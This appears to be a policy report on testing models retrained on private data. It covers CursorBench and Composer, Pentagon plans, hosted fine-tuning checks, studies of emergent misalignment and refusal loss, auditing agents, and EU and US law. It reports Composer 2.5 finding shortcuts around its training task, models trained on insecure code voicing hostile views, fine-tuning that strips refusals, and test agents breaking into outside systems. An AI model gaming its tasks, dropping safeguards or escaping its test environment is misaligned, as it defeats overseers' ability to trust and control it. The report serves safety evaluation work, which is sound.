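In one example, an engineer complains in a couple of lines that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The model gets the code and server logs that contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a separate tool that translates the code before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor assumes the answer will be correct and mainly checks whether the model understood the request.

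The median task on CursorBench changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two widely used public tests. Its description is also shorter, at 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. Public tests therefore tend to measure small, carefully specified repairs, whereas Composer was trained for large, vaguely worded jobs. Some models have also seen the public answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory.

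In Cursor's harness, retraining improved the model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by only a third as much as its score on CursorBench. An evaluator with only the public bug-fixing test would have thought the retraining much less important than Cursor did. Public tests of dangerous skills could also understate the effect of retraining. A test built from a biology company's own problems may reveal an improvement that a multiple-choice test misses, but an outside evaluator would have neither that test nor the company's training data.

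But Cursor wrote the test, trained the model for the same kind of work and marked the results. Rush says the company uses CursorBench throughout training, so its staff may have favoured choices that suited the test. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results alongside those of other tests, but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard.

Independent results for the next version, Composer 2.5, support the claim that the model is strong. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on an index of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in their makers' own coding tools at the highest effort settings. But these figures don't confirm the size of the improvement without a score for Kimi K2.5 on the same index.

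### Composer 2.5 and the Grok models

Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, two months after Composer 2, and starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. The Decoder reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and that Cursor's own training took 85% of the computing budget. Digital Applied (2026) reports gains over Composer 2 of 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 7.6 on Terminal-Bench and 11.0 on CursorBench. The Kimi K2.5 weights had not changed since their release, but the highest known score from a model built on them rose twice that spring, so an upper bound on their capability that held in March could have been wrong by May.

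Composer 2.5's improvement may not have come from more private data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it until the program's original tests passed. Cursor also began inserting hints at the point where an attempt had gone wrong, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the extra tasks. An evaluator with public code and enough computing power could use both methods.

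General-purpose models soon overtook Composer. On CursorBench 4.0, a harder version in use by November 2026, Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 27.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open general-purpose model, scored 47.7% at its highest effort setting, though it used about 31 times as many tokens. The open GLM 5.3 Flash scored 26.9% on its low setting, with token use similar to Composer's and less than a quarter of the cost. Within about six months, newer open models could equal whatever Composer 2.5 had gained from specialised training. That limits how long one retrained model stays ahead, but companies can also retrain the newer models.

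These scores can't be compared with those from earlier versions of CursorBench, because Cursor keeps changing the tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1. Digital Applied's figure of 11.0 points implies that Composer 2 would have scored about 52% on that version, nine points lower than on the original. Cursor's list for version 4.1, the current version in December, includes no Composer models.

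Private data play a much clearer role in Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how users work with code and software tools. That is in the same broad range as the 15 trillion tokens Moonshot used to turn its earlier model into Kimi K2.5. Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on research papers and science problems to make it useful for more than programming.

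An old copy of Cursor's codebase got into the training data by accident. Since CursorBench draws on work by Cursor's engineers, the model had an advantage on it, and Cursor left the result out of its announcement. Cursor says it doesn't know how large the effect was. Its table for version 3.2 still shows 66.7%, marked with an asterisk. Any deployer that trains a model on its archive could run into this problem, because tests drawn from that archive may measure memory instead of skill.

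SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor reports that the later Grok 4.7, also a joint project, has a larger base model and scores 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. The company that trains the Grok models now also owns the session data that once belonged to a separate deployer. For these models, at least, the developer could include that private data in its own tests before release.

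### Tests for dangerous skills

Very little of this evaluation concerned dangerous skills. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, including its hacking ability, in November 2025, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Neither institute appears to have published a test of Kimi K2.5, which came between these two models, but Yong and colleagues studied it independently in the experiment that stripped its safeguards.

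Neither the technical report on Composer 2 nor the announcement of Composer 2.5 gives results for biology, hacking or any other dangerous skill. As handyai notes in *Model Drop*, Composer 2.5 also came without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Cursor's additional tests cover behavior such as following instructions, handling interruptions and knowing when not to edit code.

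At first, anyone looking for tests of Composer 2's base model would have had trouble finding out which model it was. Moonshot confirmed that it was Kimi K2.5 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, but only after others had reported it. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the later technical report.

Cursor says Composer 2.5 is available only within its own product. Outsiders can give it tasks and score the results, as Artificial Analysis did, but they can't download the weights, so they can't fine-tune away its refusals or use the tampering attacks that exposed hidden knowledge in Che and colleagues' experiments. They could do both with Kimi K2.5, the open model that was retrained to make Composer 2.5. The more capable version is therefore harder to test.

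### Classified data: a plan and the systems in use

The US military has a stronger reason than any company to keep its training data from evaluators. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to have copies of commercial models trained on classified information. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a data centre cleared for secret projects, and the department would remain the sole owner of the data. Staff from the AI companies would see classified material only in rare cases and with the right clearance. OpenAI and xAI seemed the most likely partners because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

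Classified records describe past events that never became public, and a model trained on them could give more detailed answers about similar situations. Tests that OpenAI ran before handing over a copy of its model would not measure that gain.

No public source appears to confirm that such training has begun, and the systems known to be in use are different. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, an internal service with 1.7 million users that already offered Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that both new models may handle sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data within its own environment and doesn't train on it, so reading their documents doesn't produce a retrained model of the kind in the March plan.

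The military versions might still behave differently from the public ones. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon requested a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. A model that seldom refuses is close to a helpful-only version, so evaluators could estimate this part of the difference without classified data.

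A model for intelligence work already exists outside the big Pentagon service. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how the company fine-tuned a small open model to write intelligence reports for a customer in the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Scale says the model outperforms systems built on frontier models at less than 1% of the cost. It runs on portable devices, so officers could use it in the field without a connection.

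In its promotional post about this customer project, Scale doesn't name the model, describe the training data or publish any scores, so outsiders can't check how large the improvement was. The data may have been classified, or they may have been unclassified examples of good report writing. Scale also doesn't say whether officers have used the model on real missions or are only able to.

The same post gives much more detail about a project that used no secret data. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, to search the web and gather evidence from many sources. Its scores rose by 7 to 11 points on each of four public research tests, and the gains remained after Scale blocked pages containing copied answers. Scale separately trained Nemotron models to resist misuse. The test results show that post-training can improve a small model's research ability,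 but they can't replace the missing scores for the intelligence-writing model.

A classified model can still be tested. The department would have the trained weights, the data and experts with the right clearance, so it could run the tests that the original developer can't. A government body such as CAISI might do so too, if its testers had clearance and the department agreed. The original developer might learn nothing about the results, and the public would have to trust an unpublished result, quite possibly from the organisation that wanted the model.

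Some failures would be visible only to people inside the department. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could reveal information to staff who aren't cleared to see it. Evaluators could test for this only if they knew what the secret records contain, and a test that included the answers would be classified.

### Whether better coding or analysis is dangerous

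A company that improves a model's programming or report writing may add nothing to its dangerous abilities. Kumar and colleagues' Llama became better at marking essays, which nobody would expect to help with a weapon. The evidence on Cursor's model, Composer, fits this view in biology. Cursor trained it mostly on code, which contains little about laboratory work, and heavy training in one field can weaken a model's knowledge of others. Someone who wanted help with biology would have little reason to choose Composer over a newer general-purpose model.

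Hacking is harder to separate from programming. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as clumsy use of tools. Composer's training addressed some of these weaknesses by teaching the model to use tools precisely and keep track of long tasks. That training might therefore have improved Composer's hacking more than OpenAI's security puzzles improved gpt-oss's, even if Cursor never trained Composer to attack anything.

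Composer 2.5 also learned some of the relevant techniques without being asked. During training, it sometimes looked for ways around the task of rebuilding a deleted feature. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the missing code. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it needed. Security researchers and attackers both use this kind of reverse engineering. These two examples from Cursor's monitoring show that ordinary coding tasks rewarded reverse engineering until the company intervened, though they don't measure the model's hacking skill.

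Cursor drew a similar conclusion about Grok 4.5 and added new safeguards because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Grok 4.5 differs from Composer in size and breadth of training, so the safeguards don't prove that the session data made it better at hacking. handyai notes that SpaceXAI published no model card for Grok 4.5, so outsiders have no score for those capabilities.

In a simple, direct test, evaluators could give Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 the same simulated company network, tools and time limits, and compare how far each model got. Refusals would complicate the result, because outside testers can train them away only in Kimi K2.5. Cursor has the weights of both models and could do the whole comparison itself.

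In intelligence work, the risk depends on what the training records describe. A model trained to summarise political news more clearly gains little that could be used to hurt anyone. One trained on files about foreign weapons programmes might learn facts missing from public models. The military already has those facts, so the model adds little danger while it stays with cleared staff. But a small model on a portable device is easier to lose than one in a data centre, and whoever found it could question it or train it further without having the files.

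## Fine-tuning services and the loss of safety behavior

Cursor and Scale AI had the weights of the open models they retrained. Other companies use *hosted fine-tuning*, in which the customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains a model on them, and the customer sends requests to the finished model over the internet. The provider usually keeps the weights, so it has both the customer's private file and the model trained on it. It could test this combination, which outside evaluators never see.

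### What customers can tune and what providers inspect

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a training file needs at least ten examples, and 50 good ones are a sensible start. The guide lists three versions of GPT-4.1 for this kind of training, all well behind the company's current GPT-6 models. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every version customers have fine-tuned from them.

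Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. The November entries for the newer Gemini 4 models list many features but not tuning. Google Cloud customers can also use reinforcement learning and write their own scoring functions. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* lists o4-mini as available to all customers and GPT-5 as available by invitation only. The largest models available for fine-tuning are open ones. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that anyone could use the company's fine-tuning service and train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking.

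When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the new model's behavior in 13 categories, including hateful content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for harmful content in both the training data and the tuned model's output.

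### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Providers have good reason to test a fine-tuned model even when the customer's data looks harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. On average, both models then gave more harmful responses than before. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open models also became substantially less safe after training on grade-school math problems, though harmful data did more damage.

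Screening the data does not solve this. *DataShield* (2026) reports that standard toxicity filters, including OpenAI's, miss the harmless-looking examples that cause the loss. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work attributing the loss to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation, none of which a toxicity filter would flag.

Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how reliable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, excluding all safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through the data, or *epochs*. They repeated every run five times with a different random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. They then tested 150 saved versions, including those from a control experiment, on the 440 unsafe requests in the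 SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models on both datasets, and further epochs either raised it again or left it at the higher level. But runs that differed only in their seed could score very differently. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model might fulfil 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, since models usually choose their words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues show one model refusing a request on one attempt and fulfilling it on another. A provider that tests each model once could therefore approve one run and block another that differs only in its seed.

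For the control, the researchers had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This made it only slightly more harmful. The training process alone therefore does little damage, and most of the effect must come from what is new to the model in the datasets' original answers, whether content or format.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their footnotes lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released before instruction training. Those versions had little or no safety training. If the researchers did use them, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to answer requests of any kind, which is closer to a gain in capability than a loss of safety. This uncertainty matters for the size of the increase in Fraser's study but not for the general finding, because Qi's team and *RefusalGuard*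 found the effect in Llama models that already had safety training.

The same researchers also used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets, which cost $17.42 for Alpaca and $37.95 for Dolly. By contrast, these tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original. The job log shows that OpenAI spent 13 minutes evaluating the new model against its usage policies before enabling it.

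That check can't explain the lower score by itself, because a test that only passes or blocks a model does not change its answers. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also intervened during training or filtered the model's use afterwards, but an outsider cannot tell which. Despite the lower score, when the tuned GPT-4o-mini did comply with a request for hate speech, it sometimes produced abuse that the researchers never saw from the original model.

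### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow task misbehaves on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did this 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

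The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. The effect disappeared when the user in each training example had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce the effect. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a provider that only counts refusals could approve one.

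The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's team picked its eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their runs. Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12.

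The two studies disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy. Betley and colleagues concluded from experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it would not work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often did. In five of the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the intended coding skill. This never worked for the medical advice, probably because bad advice to patients closely resembles what the test measures. On OpenAI's service, where they had no intermediate versions to choose from, they cut the size of the training steps to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

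A larger comparison followed in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, among them deception, flattery and dangerous content. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models in the study, which is encouraging, though Qwen's result may have a technical cause. The low-rank adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have limited the training's effect.

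Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. These results don't necessarily conflict. The largest model in the newer study has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which the effect appeared consistently in the older study. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and Fraser's repeated runs show that relying on a single run can be risky.

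*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the phenomenon as much more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model at once, largely because the training answers differed in length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data, lowered the misalignment that standard tests could detect, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger. These triggers were sometimes hard to guess in advance.

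Fine-tuning can change how a model tends to behave while leaving its abilities much the same. Domingues and colleagues also tested the models on science questions, mathematics and instruction following. Six of the eight models' scores changed by less than two percentage points on average, including those of Llama-3.3-70B, whose misbehavior shifted by 0.306. The same training can therefore have quite different effects on the results of behavior and capability tests.

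### Safety training for Nemotron

Fine-tuning can also strengthen safety behavior when the data is chosen for that purpose. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) describes safety training for two of Nvidia's open models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and the larger Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Because a model that refuses everything would look safe, Scale paired dangerous requests with legitimate ones that resemble them.

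For Lightning, Scale used its FORTRESS benchmark, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 similar but harmless ones. For Bolt, Scale wrote 260 prompts asking the model to profile people, such as by flagging which job candidates were probably born abroad, and paired each with a lawful version that left out the profiling. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model and measure | Before | After |
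|---|---|---|
| Lightning, risk score on dangerous prompts, thinking on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Lightning, risk score on dangerous prompts, thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Lightning, over-refusal of harmless prompts, thinking on | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt, profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt, lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Supervised training alone lowered Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals, but the later stages also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Bolt did better on this measure, and its training took only 27 GPU-hours, or about $186 of computing. It still complied with roughly four in ten profiling requests.

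Scale built both the training data and the tests, so the models may have learned the style of Scale's questions. Bolt's results are some evidence against this, since it declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and law enforcement, which its training did not cover. Lightning's accuracy on graduate-level science questions did not drop. But both Nemotron models are open, and a company that fine-tunes one on its own records could unintentionally weaken the new refusals.

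### Tinker as a middle stage

Thinking Machines argues that services such as Tinker belong between open weights and *inference access*, in which people can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. Customers can bring their own data and training methods, but the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and cut off anyone who abuses the model.

Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning allows more misuse than prompting, citing the tampering experiments by Che and colleagues. It considers the extra risk worth taking because each stage produces evidence about whether the next would be safe and gives defenders time to prepare. It points out that the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

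The argument is sound for a model whose weights are secret, but it applies much less well to Tinker as it stands. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights of Inkling were available for download when the model went live on Tinker. Kimi K2 Thinking is also an open model. If Thinking Machines banned a customer from tuning either model, the customer could tune the same weights elsewhere. According to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, a market research note, customers can also download the versions they have tuned. The provider can't monitor what customers do with those versions after downloading them.

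OpenAI's closed models show what the middle stage could look like. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on that subject. The flag was a false alarm, but it shows that OpenAI was monitoring how people used its models.

### What a provider's check could catch

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how well a provider could spot harmful fine-tuning jobs. They collected eight models tuned to misbehave and five tuned on harmless data, all through OpenAI's service. The eight harmful models had got past the service's existing defences. An AI agent audited each model 20 times. It could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run tests adapted to what it found.

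The agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones. A standard benchmark of harmful requests, used alone, flagged 19.4%. Much of the agent's advantage came from access to the customer's data, because some of the models misbehaved only in circumstances that the data revealed.

Even so, false alarms would swamp a busy service. If a share $q$ of all jobs is harmful, the chance that a flagged job really is harmful is

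$$P = \frac{0.562\,q}{0.562\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}$$

If one job in a thousand is harmful, $P$ is about 5%, and 19 of every 20 flags would fall on honest customers. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five models. Some of the agent's errors were also arguable, because harmless training had weakened some models' safety and the agent detected this.

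None of these checks measures whether a model has become more capable. OpenAI's 13 categories all concern what the model is willing to produce. The title of a May 2026 thread on the OpenAI community forum calls one of the company's checks "refusals_v3", which is consistent with that focus. Egler and colleagues classified a model trained on facts about the role of proteins in disease as one of their five harmless models, which makes sense in a search for models that comply with harmful requests. To determine whether that model had learned more biology, a capability evaluation would need its biology scores from before and after fine-tuning.

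Suppose a vaccine company uploads ten years of laboratory records to fine-tune a model. The tuned model refuses every openly dangerous request and passes the provider's safety check in all 13 categories. It may also have become much better at finding faults in virus experiments, which the check would not detect. The provider could measure that improvement directly, though it might first have to train a copy of the model not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

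Because of the cost, a provider is unlikely to run a full set of biology and hacking tests after a job that earned it $17.42. It could test only the jobs most likely to add knowledge, but a job's price would be a poor way to identify them. Microsoft's service pauses reinforcement-learning jobs at $5,000 as a spending limit, while Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing virus knowledge in their largest protein model for less than $100. The subject and size of the training file would probably be better signals.

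OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations of a tuned model, but its guide does not require this. Once its fine-tuning service closes, some of those customers will presumably move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider will run even the 13 behavior tests.

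## Which modified models the law requires to be tested

When a company trains an open-weight model on its own machines, only a law can require anyone to test the result. The European Union has a rule for such companies, and laws in California and New York may apply to a few of them. All of these depend mainly on how much computing power the training uses, so a company can add almost any private data without crossing a threshold if the training run is small enough.

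### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that other people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it does not specify when they become providers too. The EU's executive gave its answer on 18 July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A *downstream modifier*, someone other than the original developer who changes the model, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is roughly the large-scale risk that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models.) As an indicative test, the Commission compares the computing power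 used for the modification with the computing power used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \frac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

Both quantities are counts of arithmetic operations. Many developers keep $C_{\text{orig}}$ secret, so a modifier may not know it. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a third of one of two general thresholds. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose above $10^{23}$ operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$. The fallback is therefore about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for someone modifying a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for someone modifying any other general-purpose model.

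The fallback is usually stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute, since most original models will have passed the general threshold, often by a wide margin. For a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the actual third is 40 times the fallback. Customers who modify a model can therefore become providers because its developer kept the training compute secret.

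A third of the training run for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is 700,000 H100 hours, which cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The adversary in OpenAI's worst-case study could therefore have spent $1 million making the model more dangerous without becoming a provider.

An earlier draft of the rule would have covered far more people. The European Commission (2025) consulted on its plans until 22 May that year, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says the draft set a fixed threshold of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. With the H100 speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked example, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, or $3,400. For someone modifying gpt-oss, the final threshold is about 400 times higher.

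The European Commission intended few modifiers to count as providers. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, a small training run that drastically changed a model's capabilities might still make the modifier a provider. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since it equates exceptional circumstances with crossing the threshold.

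### What a modifier would have to do

Most modifiers who crossed the threshold would have to keep technical records, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but only for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU would also need a representative there. The public summary could be awkward for a company with confidential data, but none of these duties would require a modifier to look for dangerous capabilities.

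That obligation applies if the original model already counts as having systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks. The modifier must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Under the Commission's assumptions, the gpt-oss training run used about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, though other computing, such as generating private training data, could add to the total. Unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk anyway, someone could modify it past the one-third line and still have to do only the paperwork. METR's hypothetical start-up, which retrains gpt-oss on biology and releases the new weights, might also be exempt from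 some of the paperwork, because the Act relaxes several duties for freely licensed models without systemic risk.

Some deployers keep their models for internal use. The European Commission counts this as placing a model on the market only when the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A drug company that tuned a model to plan its own experiments could argue that neither condition applies.

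With hosted fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the customer or the provider has modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, a provider such as OpenAI might count as the modifier. The tuned version would then arguably be part of the original model's lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the lifecycle. This could give them a legal reason to test tuned versions for new capabilities as well as refusals.

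### What the original developer must anticipate

The Commission says large-scale modifiers must test their modified models because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such large changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes, which include nearly all fine-tuning on private data.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misuse actors could, for example by fine-tuning it. Their tests should also match the model's expected use. They should build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

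This resembles OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and has the same limitation, because the developer still lacks its customers' private data. A vaccine company that fine-tunes the model also isn't a misuse actor, so a developer could match what every attacker on its list can do and still underestimate what the company's model will be able to do.

A provider that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission warns that it may ask such providers for more information, including about modifications over a model's whole lifecycle. Those requests would help only with modifications the provider knows about, and providers don't know about most of what people do with downloaded weights.

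### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

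The best-known cases concern original developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. During tests, the companies' AI agents had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing. A deployer that describes its fine-tuned model as an internal research project might raise the same objection.

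The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team this small will probably concentrate on the largest developers and leave modifiers to judge for themselves whether they have crossed the legal threshold.

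That judgement is hard to check. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in estimates of training compute. A modifier that had used 40% of the original model's training compute could, in good faith, estimate 31% and conclude that the rule did not apply.

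### California and New York count the total

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and approved by the governor on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

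It is unclear how the definition applies to a company that modifies another company's model. Suppose a developer uses $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train an open model and a second company uses $10^{24}$ to fine-tune it. If the original run counts towards the second company's total, that company becomes a frontier developer by adding half a percent. If only its own operations count, it reaches just 1% of the $10^{26}$ threshold. The second reading seems more likely, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used" and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

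Even a modifier that qualified as a frontier developer might not have to test anything. Frontier developers that release a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a basic report covering matters such as its intended uses. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These large developers must write and follow a safety framework or risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But they choose their own capability thresholds and decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. Lawmakers amended the bill to confine the frameworks to large developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

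SB 53 may do more through its requirements for the original developer. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment. A large developer that releases open weights should therefore consider what people might do by retraining them, although the law doesn't require it to run the kind of experiment OpenAI ran.

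The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but this exclusion would not cover facts found only in a private archive. The law excludes lawful federal government activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It would therefore place few requirements on a commercial model that the Pentagon trained on classified records.

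New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. As in California, the heaviest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning could push a model over the threshold even if its pretraining did not.

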